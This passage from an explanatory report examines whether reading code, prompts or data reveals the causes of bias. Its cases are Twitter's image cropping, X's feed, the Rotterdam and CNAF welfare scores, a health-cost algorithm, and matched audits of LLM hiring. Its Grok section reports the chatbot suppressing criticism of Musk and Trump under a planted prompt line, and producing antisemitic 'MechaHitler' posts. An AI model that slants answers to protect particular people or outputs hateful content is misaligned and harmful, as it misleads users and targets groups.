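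Compression also changes bias unevenly in large language models. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 50 quantized models, up to 21% of responses changed from biased to unbiased or the reverse, even when the overall bias score stayed the same. Bias worsened by as much as 18.6% for some groups and improved by as much as 14.1% for others, with no consistent pattern across model families. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that stronger compression produced more stereotyped answers in models that had previously avoided them, though one model, Qwen2.5, was largely unaffected.

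To measure the effect of one line of code, researchers have to train or run models with and without it, preferably several times. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker and colleagues compared populations of 30 models to avoid mistaking training noise for an effect of compression.

### From many runs to one deployed model

These experiments describe what a procedure tends to produce, but a company normally deploys one model. In the income experiment, every run had average odds of roughly 6% or more. Chance alone can't explain that, and the likely causes are things the runs shared, such as the data and the design. Chance could explain why one run ended near 9% and another near 6%. But an investigator who has only a single model at 8% can't work out how much of that came from the seed.

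Rerunning the training would help, if someone could afford it. Ganesh and colleagues cite a cost of about $450,000 to train a model of roughly GPT-3's quality once. They suggest a cheaper method: measuring disparity in versions saved during a single run. In their small networks, the spread across those versions closely matched the spread across separate runs. Pythia-6.9b is a reason for caution, because a gap that opens late and stays open would look like random variation with this method.

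The company may also have compared several trained models before choosing one to deploy. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) found that retraining often changed disparity much more than accuracy, so a company could look for a fairer model by training several and comparing them. If a company trained 20 models and released one, that selection would be a human design choice, and the reason for it might appear in an email or a meeting note rather than in the code.

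A rejected applicant is likely to want to know why the model rejected her, and reruns don't show that. Suppose a company retrained its hiring model 50 times and only three of the new models rejected her. She would have good grounds for calling her rejection arbitrary, but she still wouldn't know which details of her application had lowered her score in the model the company used.

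## Deployed systems whose opened code did not show the origin

Researchers trained most of the models in those experiments themselves, so they could change the seed and retrain. An outsider trying to explain a real product's behaviour has to work with whatever its owner releases. Twitter, its successor X and the city of Rotterdam each released code for a system that critics suspected of bias. People could answer some questions by reading the code, but they had to run or test the systems to find out whom the systems favoured, and even then part of the cause remained unknown.

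### Twitter's image cropping

In 2018 Twitter began using a neural network to choose which part of a photo to show in the preview. In September 2020 users complained that when a picture contained a Black person and a white person, the preview tended to show the white one. The best-known example was a tall, narrow image with Barack Obama at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell at the other.

*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), a study by three Twitter employees, explained how the system worked. The network gave each point on a grid a saliency score, which predicted how much people would look at that part of the picture. It had learned to do this from eye-tracking data, which recorded where people looked in other pictures. Ordinary code then found the highest-scoring point and cropped the picture to the required shape, keeping that point inside. If the scores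 on the left and right sides were almost symmetrical, the code cropped to the centre instead.

A reader of the cropping code can follow everything that happens after the scoring. If two faces are far apart, the preview will show whichever one contains the highest-scoring point. None of these steps refers to race or sex, and the scores come from the network's weights, so a reader can't tell from the code which face will usually be shown.

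Twitter had tested its image cropping for racial and gender bias. *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes how the company put two faces into one image and recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point. Twitter repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups, such as white and Black or male and female, and said that its analyses had not shown either kind of bias.

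That test was too small to be very reassuring. A system with no preference should choose each face half the time, but with 200 trials the result can easily be seven percentage points off by chance. If the system really chose white faces 54% of the time, a test of that size would miss the preference about four times in five.

Yee and colleagues used photos of celebrities and made 10,000 comparisons for each pair of groups, which reduced the margin of error to about one point. They released their code with the results. The table combines figures from their paper with those in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021).

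| Faces compared | Group the crop favoured | How often it won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

The users were right about race, although the disparity was smaller than the most widely shared examples suggested. Some had also complained that the crop favored men over women, but on these photos it favored women.

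Yee and colleagues then scored each photo separately and compared the highest scores, instead of joining two photos and scoring the result. The preference for women hardly changed. But among men the racial preference reversed, with Black men now winning more often than white men, and among women the preference for white faces shrank. A face's score evidently depended on the rest of the picture, which makes it hard to say whether the model scores white faces higher.

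The code did show one contributing cause. Its rule of always taking the highest-scoring point turns a tiny difference in scores into a one-sided result. If two people in a group photo score 0.51 and 0.50, the rule picks the first for the preview every time, whoever posts the photo. A rule that chose between them in proportion to their scores would pick each about half the time. Yee and colleagues call this "argmax bias" and argue that it matters more on a social network, where a few images reach very large audiences. But the rule can't have produced the racial disparity by itself, because if both groups' scores had followed the same distribution, each group would still have won about half of the 10,000 comparisons.

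Yee and colleagues suggest that the scores may have differed because the network favours high contrast. Most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out, and dark eyes also stand out more in a lighter face. They call this explanation speculative, but support it with an informal test by a Twitter user, who tried 92 pairs of faces from a research collection, the Chicago Face Database, on plain white backgrounds. The network favoured Black faces in that test, as the contrast explanation would predict.

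A later test with faces from the same collection gave the opposite result. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, copied the tall format of the Obama–McConnell image, with a white space between the two faces. Twitter's system chose white women over Black women in 409 of 500 images, and white men over Black men in 294 of 500. Contrast with a white background can't easily account for both results. Prabhu and colleagues warn that altering one detail, such as the image's shape, lighting or background, could radically change the outcome, and that anyone could exploit this to make the system look fair.

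Apple's cropping system, which had also learned from people's eye movements, favoured Black faces over white ones in the same images, by 396 to 104 among women and 363 to 137 among men. Knowing that a model learned from eye-tracking data therefore isn't enough to predict which race it will favour.

The two teams disagreed more openly about how the model cropped women's bodies. Users had complained that the preview sometimes showed a woman's chest or legs and cut off her head. Yee and colleagues examined 100 photos of women and 100 of men, and found that at most three in each group had a crop centred away from the head. In those few, the highest-scoring point was on something like a shirt number or a badge. They concluded that they had no evidence of a "male gaze" in the model.

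Prabhu and colleagues collected 336 full-length photos of women at red-carpet events, taken in front of walls covered in logos. Twitter's system cropped 138 of them, or 41%, to the body. The proportion ranged from 19% to 79% across albums.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Prabhu and colleagues also found that the highest point often fell on a logo or an accessory, and the crop then happened to land on the woman's body. They chose photos in which this was likely, so 41% is not an estimate for photos of women in general. They also included no men, so their test doesn't show whether men in front of the same logos would have fared better. It does show that the problem was avoidable, since Apple's system kept the face in all of these photos and Google's cut into it in only three. The cause of the crop may also make no difference to a woman whose head is missing from the preview.

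By then outsiders could run the system as often as they liked, and in August 2021 Twitter held a contest to find further biases. The winning entry altered faces and showed that the model favoured slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned ones. Other entrants found that it rarely chose people with white hair, and that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes and lighter-skinned emojis over darker ones. Twitter concluded that such biases "are often learned from the training data". That may well be true, but none of the entries it described retrained the model on different data, and Yee and colleagues had said that they did not study the role of the eye-tracking records. There was also some doubt about what the data were, because the company's researchers listed three public datasets, while an earlier company blog post, as Prabhu and colleagues point out, also mentioned "some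 third-party saliency data".

Twitter fixed the problem without settling any of this. In May 2021 it stopped using the system for photos with standard proportions on its mobile apps and showed them in full.

### X's feed

The dispute over X's feed is about political slant. Before Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in 2022, many conservatives complained that the site was hiding their posts. Critics have since accused Musk of promoting his own posts and views he agrees with. European data protection law treats political opinion as sensitive information, but the main US federal law against job discrimination doesn't list it as a protected trait. The feed is still a useful case because X has released more of its code than other large social networks have, and in several stages.

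X first published code for its feed in 2023 and made a major update in 2025. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined how much an outsider could learn from the 2025 version. Such audits are very rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 studies of algorithms, only one of which had inspected source code directly.

The repository has about 615,000 lines, too many to read from start to finish, so Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code, data or model that produced it. They also checked that the live feed could still reach each piece of code. X had left old code in place, and without this check they would have reported 36 missing settings that the current feed never used.

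They found 13 places where working code depended on something X hadn't released. The most important missing component was the ranking model, which predicts the chance that a user will react to a post in various ways, such as liking it or replying. The code multiplies each prediction by a coefficient and adds up the results. X calls these coefficients "weights", but people choose them, unlike the model's learned weights. All 30 coefficients in the release had a default value of zero, which would give every post the same base score. X set the real values elsewhere.

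The code did help answer one question about political slant. X's language model, Grok, could label posts as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label was only for metrics and did not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, ranking step or model input that used it, so they could rule out this obvious route to slant within the published code. They couldn't establish whether unreleased services used the label.

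Other Grok labels, including one for spam, could remove posts from the feed. The release didn't define these labels, because Grok assigned them and the released code only received the results. Bekavac and Mayer point out that such labels could systematically disadvantage some speakers, and that the release gave an auditor no way to check whether they did.

In January 2026 X published the code of a new system in a separate repository. The old system had relied on many hand-engineered features, which are inputs defined by engineers, such as a score for an author's reputation. X (2026) wrote that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A transformer, the type of network used in language models, now predicts a user's reactions from the posts they previously liked, replied to or shared. Engineers still wrote the filters, and the system still multiplies predictions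 by coefficients, but people now make far fewer of the choices about which posts are relevant.

PPC Land (2026) reported that X's January release contained no trained weights, training data or coefficient values. It also had no development history, because X published the whole repository in one batch. In its notes on the Phoenix model, X described the contents as "JAX example code" (JAX is a software library for building neural networks).

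Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, considered the new release less transparent than it seemed. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, he argued that political preferences no longer have to appear in the code, because the model can learn them. He thinks populist and right-wing accounts get a disproportionate share of reactions by provoking anger, so a model that learns to predict reactions will promote them without any instruction from Musk. This plausibly explains how slant could come from the training data, but nobody outside X could test it with this release, which had no trained weights.

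In May, X added a trained model, but only a "mini" version with two layers. Outsiders can use it to see how the parts fit together and to run the whole process. It is poor evidence about the feed that people actually see, because models trained with identical code can treat groups differently, and this one was also much smaller than a production system would normally be. The scoring formula still had no numbers in it.

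X released the numbers on 13 August. Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, quotes the company as hoping that people could judge for themselves "whether the system is fair". Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, gives the main coefficients as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a post by copying its link, and −234 for reporting a post. The coefficient for a reply was previously 13.5, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026).

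These coefficients are human design choices that anyone can now read, but they are easy to misread. The code multiplies the coefficient for each reaction, such as a like or a report, by the predicted chance that this particular viewer will react that way, not by the number of people who have done so. Some people took the figures to mean that one report cancels 468 likes, and X had to add an explanation the next day. X said that the predicted chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like.

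An example shows what the coefficients leave open. Suppose the model predicts a 5% chance that a user will like either of two posts, but a 4% chance of a reply to the first and 2% to the second. Counting only those reactions, the scores are:

first post: 0.5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.225

second post: 0.5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.125

The code shows why replies matter so much, but not why the model predicts more replies to the first post, or whether it tends to predict more replies to posts from one political side. Those predictions depend on weights learned from people's past behavior.

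The August release also included the code that X uses to train Phoenix, but with synthetic data in place of users' real activity. Antipov does not mention a release of the full model's trained weights. An outsider could therefore train a model with this code without reproducing the one X uses.

An outsider also cannot tell from a repository whether the company is running that code. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk promised in July 2026 to open the entire codebase and invite third parties to check that it matched the live system. Such a check would be valuable, but it would confirm only that X had published the code it runs.

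The best evidence about slant comes from an experiment that didn't rely on the code. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. The experiment ran in the summer of 2023, so the results apply to the older system and not to Phoenix.

Among people who had used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved to the right on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties didn't change measurably. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led them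 to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch.

Gauthier and colleagues also collected posts from some participants' feeds and found that the algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media. This shows that the feed was slanted, but not why. X might have chosen settings that produced the slant, or the model might have learned it from users' reactions. An earlier study they cite found that Twitter's algorithm, introduced in 2016, already favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company. His instructions are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though they could be part of it.

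### Rotterdam's welfare model

Investigators in Rotterdam eventually had nearly everything that outsiders lacked at X, and they were examining an easier kind of model. From 2017 to 2021 the city used machine learning to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for possible fraud. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED*, reports that the system calculated a risk score for each person from 315 pieces of information, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' impressions. The system had learned from 12,707 past investigations.

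The model was a set of 500 decision trees, not a neural network. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as "Is this person a woman?" and "Does she have children?", that leads to a number. The model adds up the numbers from all the trees. Training sets the questions and the numbers, as it sets a neural network's weights. But anyone with the model file can read each question in plain terms, which isn't possible with the nodes of a deep network.

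The city first released the code, which showed how it had built the model but not how the finished decision trees scored people. It later released the model file and then, by accident, the training data.

Even with the file, reading the trees one at a time shows little about how sex affects a person's score. Suppose one tree adds 0.10 to every man's score, 0.05 to the score of a woman without children, and 0.30 to the score of a woman with children. In this tree, being a woman lowers a childless person's score by 0.05 and raises a parent's by 0.20. Another tree might split people by sex and language, and a third by sex and age. The total effect of sex on a person's score is the sum of its effects in every tree, and with 500 trees, running the model is far easier than working out that sum by reading.

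The journalists changed details in a person's record, ran the model again and compared the risk scores. They concluded that the system discriminated by ethnicity, age, sex and parenthood. Ethnicity could affect the score through proxies such as language skills.

These tests located the discrimination in the trained model, and the data made it possible to look for an earlier cause. But the records covered only people the city had already investigated. If caseworkers had looked harder at some groups, they would have found more violations there, and the model would have learned to treat those groups as riskier. The records alone can't distinguish this from a real difference in how often people broke the rules, because they don't show what investigators would have found among everyone else.

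The city's code also contained a script for checking the model's fairness, but the city never used it. A reviewer reading the code might reasonably have assumed that it had. To find out, the reviewer would have to ask the people who ran the system or look for records of the results.

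## Cases in which code or written instructions did show a cause

Reading code or instructions has worked better when a person wrote the cause into them. A system prompt is in ordinary language, a benefits office's program may contain its whole scoring formula, and training code has to specify what the model should predict. Even then, readers have mostly formed only a suspicion, which someone had to check by running the system or looking at data.

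### Grok's instructions

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok, whose system prompt was public. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025, X users found a new line in the prompt instructing Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". An xAI engineer blamed a recent hire, and the company removed the line. This is close to the best case for finding a cause by reading instructions, because the line named the two people it protected and its purpose was clear without an experiment.

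In May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic.

Grok's behaviour in July was harder to explain. On 8 July it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Maginative (2025), it also told users that people with surnames like "Steinberg" kept turning up in anti-white activism. According to xAI's account, reproduced in full on the Dutch web page *Groks instructies*, an update to code upstream of the chatbot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July added 11 old instructions to those Grok was already receiving. The old instructions stayed active for 16 hours.

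To find out which of the 11 mattered, xAI ran ablations, tests that remove or neutralise parts of a system to see whether its behaviour changes. It blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the other two were instructions to understand a post's tone and reflect it, and to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. The company deleted the whole restored set, then simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the behaviour to confirm that it had stopped.

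A reader who had the 11 instructions but couldn't run Grok would have struggled to pick out those three. None of the 11 mentions Jews or Hitler. Two lines that xAI did not blame look at least as suspicious as the request to sound human. One called Grok "maximally based", internet slang for being unapologetically blunt, and the other told it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media.

Outsiders were also reading a different text. PolitiFact notes that over the 4 July weekend xAI had updated the public prompt, telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described the complaints that followed. When the antisemitic posts appeared, the second instruction was an obvious possible cause. It isn't among the 11 lines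 that xAI listed, but the company's statement doesn't rule it out, since it mentions no test of that instruction. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that xAI removed such permissions from Grok 3's prompt after the incident, which suggests some doubt inside the company, although the prompt for the newer Grok 4 still allowed well-supported "politically incorrect" statements.

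Another reason to be cautious about xAI's account is that it gives no figures, such as how often Grok produced antisemitic replies with and without each line. It also relies heavily on the idea that Grok was copying the tone of users' posts. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the offensive replies came without any such prompting. The historian Angus Johnston, cited in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*, also rejected the suggestion that users had simply manipulated Grok. An instruction to match a post's tone can't easily explain an antisemitic reply to an inoffensive post, though the line about giving offence might.

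xAI's statement also described the faulty update as independent of the underlying language model. Within a day or so, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

Both can be right, because the update may have triggered the posts without changing the model, while the model's training supplied their content. An instruction to be blunt and human doesn't contain the idea that a Jewish surname is a bad sign, so that association must have come from somewhere else, most likely the training data. xAI's ablations changed the instructions and kept the model the same, so they could measure only the effect of the instructions. Measuring the model's share would require giving the same 11 lines to other models and counting how many produce praise of Hitler.

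The *New York Times* ran a more systematic test of Grok's prompts, though it measured political slant, not antisemitism. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters applied the prompts xAI had used at various dates through Grok's programming interface and asked 41 political questions each time. By 11 July the changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A version for businesses, which runs without these prompts, gave more neutral answers. The instructions therefore had an effect, but not the shift on every subject that a reader might have expected from the words "politically incorrect" in the prompt.

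A few days after the July incident, Grok 4 gave "MechaHitler" as its surname. Willison (2025) reports that xAI traced this answer to a web search. The model had no surname, so it searched for one online and found a viral meme about the earlier posts. The same product had produced the same word for a different reason, so rereading the three lines blamed for the July incident would not have revealed the cause.

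### Party labels in Twitter's code

Unlike a prompt, which is an instruction, a label in a program may have no effect on anyone. When Twitter published parts of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023, readers soon found the labels "author_is_democrat", "author_is_republican" and "author_is_elon". Many took them as a sign that Twitter was treating authors differently by party or favoring its owner.

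*Elon Musk's open-source Twitter code is 'completely dishonest'* (Robison, 2023) reports that comments in Twitter's published code described the labels as "used purely for metrics collection" and as a way to avoid changes that hurt one group more than others. Musk claimed he hadn't known about the labels and thought they made no sense. Several observers pointed out that the published code didn't show how the company used it, and an engineer who searched the release found none of the trained models.

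The labels show that somebody at Twitter had decided to sort authors by party and to track Musk separately, but not that the ranking favoured anyone. Even if the comment is accurate, it doesn't rule out the labels affecting what people see. Suppose engineers test a change to the feed, see that it reduces the audience for Republicans' posts, and drop it. The label has then affected the feed through the engineers' decision, although no line of code connects it to the ranking. Whether that is a sensible check for bias or a way of favouring one side depends on which changes the engineers dropped, so their records of past tests would be much better evidence than the code.

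### A benefits score with its weights in the code

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, gives recipients a risk score to help decide whose file to check. The score is far simpler than a neural network or Rotterdam's 500 trees. It uses about 40 parameters, and the program contains the weight of each. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained two versions of the program, used between 2010 and 2018, and published them with its analysis, *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries*, in November 2023. CNAF had first sent a copy with almost all the variable names hidden, and a few stayed hidden in the final copy.

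A parliamentary question in the Assemblée nationale explains the arithmetic. Each circumstance has a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89. The program adds up a person's coefficients and converts the total into a risk between 0 and 1. The standard formula for this kind of conversion is:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

For someone whose total is −3, for example, a new circumstance with the largest coefficient, 0.89, raises the risk from 0.047 to 0.108. For someone whose total is −6, the same circumstance raises it only from 0.002 to 0.006. La Quadrature du Net likewise calculated that a separation or a house move made practically no difference to a well-off recipient but could push someone on the minimum income benefit over the threshold for a check.

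Here, reading the code was enough to show that unemployment, low income and receiving the minimum income benefit raised the score. Receiving the disabled adults' allowance while working was among the parameters that raised it most. Only disabled people can get that allowance, so the code gave some of them higher scores because of a benefit tied directly to a protected trait.

The effect on single parents was less obvious. The published models had no variable for single mothers, and in minutes that CNAF (2025) published, its ethics committee cites the exclusion of gender and nationality as support for the absence of direct discrimination. La Quadrature du Net invented five households, each with two children, and ran the formula on them. A single parent on the minimum wage scored higher than a couple who both earned it. One reason was a variable that counts the months worked by the heads of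 the household over a year, which has a maximum of 24 for a couple and 12 for a single parent. Women head about 80% of single-parent families, so the count works as a proxy for sex. The group warns that it had to guess many details of these households and that the scores are only indicative.

The agency's own records provided better evidence. Minutes of a working group of the committee, in CNAF (2025), give figures for the version introduced in 2018. Single-parent families accounted for 27% of large, long-running overpayments but 49% of the top 1% of scores. Reading the code could not have revealed either percentage. The disparity doesn't by itself prove that the scores were wrong, because if a group's overpayments are easier to predict, even an accurate model will put more of that group among the top scores.

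In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn CNAF's refusal to stop using the algorithm. A year later, the equality ombudswoman told the court that the algorithm was discriminatory, according to the Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026). On 15 January 2026, CNAF published the code of its current model.

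That was the wrong version for the case. CNAF had just replaced its 2018 model, and the plaintiffs were challenging a decision made while the 2018 model was in use. They requested the older code on 28 January. La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court in February that they had not received a reply, and the case was still undecided then.

CNAF (2026) says the new model leaves out the most sensitive or contestable variables. A reader can now check whether a particular variable was removed, but removing it may not change much. La Quadrature du Net predicted in 2023 that CNAF could drop the variables for the disability allowance and the minimum income benefit but keep one for benefits that require a quarterly declaration of income. That variable would pick out many of the same people. The group also says an internal CNAF study from 2025 recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects, and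 its court filing adds that the study covered both the old and new models.

### What the model predicts

La Quadrature du Net thinks the choice of what to predict matters more than the individual variables. CNAF promoted its score as a tool against fraud, but built it to detect overpayments, most of which are honest mistakes. Those mistakes are most common among people on benefits with complicated rules, who also tend to be poor. A model that predicts overpayments well will therefore select poor households for inspection, whichever variables it uses.

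CNAF looks for overpayments rather than underpayments because recipients or local offices eventually correct 90% of underpayments, compared with 40% of overpayments. The burden of the checks is still uneven.

The best-known study of such a choice is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues. American hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care, such as more nursing time and easier appointments. The algorithm predicted each patient's costs for the coming year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. It did not use race as an input.

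Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify automatically. Giving equally sick patients equal access would have raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

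The algorithm predicted costs as intended. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same medical costs. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Using predicted cost as a measure of need therefore understated Black patients' needs.

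To check whether the target was responsible, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same inputs and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. A new target that combined cost with health reduced the measured bias by 84%.

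Someone reading the training code would have found the target in a line or two, and a good reader might well have objected that cost isn't the same as need. But they couldn't have told from the code which group the target would disadvantage. The same target would have favoured Black patients if they had cost $1,800 more than equally sick white patients, and it would have made little difference between the two groups if costs had matched. The size and direction of the effect were in the hospital's records. Even so, the reader would have known what to look for in those records, which most readers of deep learning code would not.

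### Filters that remove more of one group

Code for preparing data is another promising place to look, because it consists mostly of explicit rules about which records to keep. Suppose an employer has records of 400 women and 600 men who were past applicants. Before training a hiring model, an engineer removes everyone with an employment gap of more than a year, perhaps because those records are messier.

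| Stage | Women | Men | Women's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All records | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| After the filter | 200 | 540 | 27% |

The filter does not refer to sex. Someone reading the code might guess that it removes more women than men, but would need the records to know that it removes half of the women and a tenth of the men. Other steps that remove people are easier to miss. If a program combines a table of applicants with a table of test results and keeps only people in both, it drops every applicant who never took the test, even though no line looks like a filter.

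Stefan Grafberger, Julia Stoyanovich and Sebastian Schelter built mlinspect for this problem and described it in *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021). The tool works on ordinary Python programs that use common data libraries, without requiring engineers to rewrite them. As the program runs, mlinspect maps its operations and tracks which group each record belongs to, even after the program has deleted the column that recorded the group. It can then compare each group's share of the data before and after every operation and flag any step that reduces a share by more than a chosen amount. Kroll and colleagues recommended this combination of using the code to decide where to look and running it to see what happens there.

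The tool needs group labels, and many employers don't record race. A flagged step also isn't necessarily a cause of discrimination. In the toy hiring model, a filter that removed half the women wouldn't change the penalty that training produces for club members, as long as some members and some non-members remained. A filter that removed every non-member would do far more damage, because the penalty would then depend on chance. An engineer can find out which kind of filter they have by training the model with and without it.

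## Testing a model with matched inputs

An investigator who can't get a company's code can often still use its product. In a matched test, the investigator submits inputs that are identical except for a signal of a protected trait, such as a name, and compares the outputs. This requires only black-box access, the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. The journalists in Rotterdam did much the same when they altered people's records, although they also had the model file.

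The method comes from studies of human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes the best-known one, in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up CVs. CVs with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

### From one pair to a result

An auditor first chooses a signal of group membership, which could be a name, a pronoun, a stated race or a way of writing. Using several names per group is sensible, because a difference in outputs between Emily and Lakisha might come from something about those two names other than race.

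The inputs for both groups have to be identical except for what signals the group, which is easy to get wrong. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, reworded their instructions, reran part of a hiring test, and found what looked like a difference of 0.32 against Black applicants. But the Black and White names were on different applications. When they compared matching applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

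The auditor then runs each input several times, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) call the rate at which this happens the noise floor. If a model changes its decision in 9% of pairs when the name changes, and also in 9% when nothing changes, the names have had no visible effect. A noise floor of 9% is plausible, since Young and Matthews cite a study in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of repeat runs, and in 17.9% when the decision was about caution with controlled drugs.

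Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of job applications, each once under a White name and once under a Black name, with these results:

| | Passes under the Black name | Fails under the Black name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes under the White name | 480 | 60 |
| Fails under the White name | 30 | 430 |

The model passes 540 applications under White names and 510 under Black names, a gap of three percentage points. In 910 pairs both versions got the same result, so those pairs can't show which group the model favours. The other 90 split 60 to 30. If the names had no effect, each of these would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues use, measures how far the split is from even:

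(|60 − 30| − 1)² / (60 + 30) = 29² / 90 ≈ 9.3

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a value this high about one time in 450. If the 90 pairs had split 48 to 42, the value would have been about 0.3, which chance often produces.

When an auditor makes many comparisons, some are likely to cross the one-in-twenty threshold by chance. Young and Matthews made 1,386, so about 69 would have crossed it even if no model treated any group differently. Statistical corrections therefore require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

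An even split doesn't rule out discrimination either. If the model favoured the Black name in 45 pairs and the White name in another 45, the gap would be zero, but the model might favour Black names for some jobs and White names for others, or its outputs might vary at random. The auditor needs the repeat runs to tell which is happening.

### Recent results in hiring, lending and medicine

Gao and colleagues ran this test on 14 language models, with 6,006 real job postings and 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates. Each model had to answer yes or no to giving a candidate a phone interview. These are five of the results:

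| Model and release year | Yes to White name only | Yes to Black name only | Pairs with different answers | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 2023 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | 2.12 in favour of White names |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | 3.01 in favour of Black names |
| GPT-oss-120b, 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | 0.16, not significant |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 2026 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | 0.14, not significant |
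| GLM-5.1, 2026 | 511 | 895 | 5.9% | 1.60 in favour of Black names |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White names, and the only one that significantly favoured men. Seven of the other 13 favoured Black names even after correction for multiple comparisons. Gao and colleagues think later training may have caused a reversal between generations. They may be right, but they tested only one model from the older generation.

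I would be wary of the results with no significant gap, too.

GPT-oss-120b gave different answers for the two names in almost 12% of pairs (2,803), but the differences favored each name about equally often. Gao and colleagues treated each decision as repeatable because they had set the models' randomness to zero, but Vohra and Ravikiran point out that this setting doesn't guarantee identical answers. Without measuring how often the model's answer changes when the same prompt is repeated, nobody can tell how many of the differences came from the names.

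Another hiring study found a gender gap in the opposite direction. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering two genders and six ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary, with each model acting as both an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the men's versions.

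Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini. In the first, it was 1.85 percentage points more likely to answer yes for women. In the second, when it acted as a recruiter, its pay estimates were $899 higher for men. An employer who used it for both tasks might therefore favour women when shortlisting but offer men higher pay.

Part of the salary gap came from wording, because the men's CVs contained adjectives such as "decisive" and the women's contained ones such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues repeated the test on 300 CVs with the same adjectives for men and women. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts.

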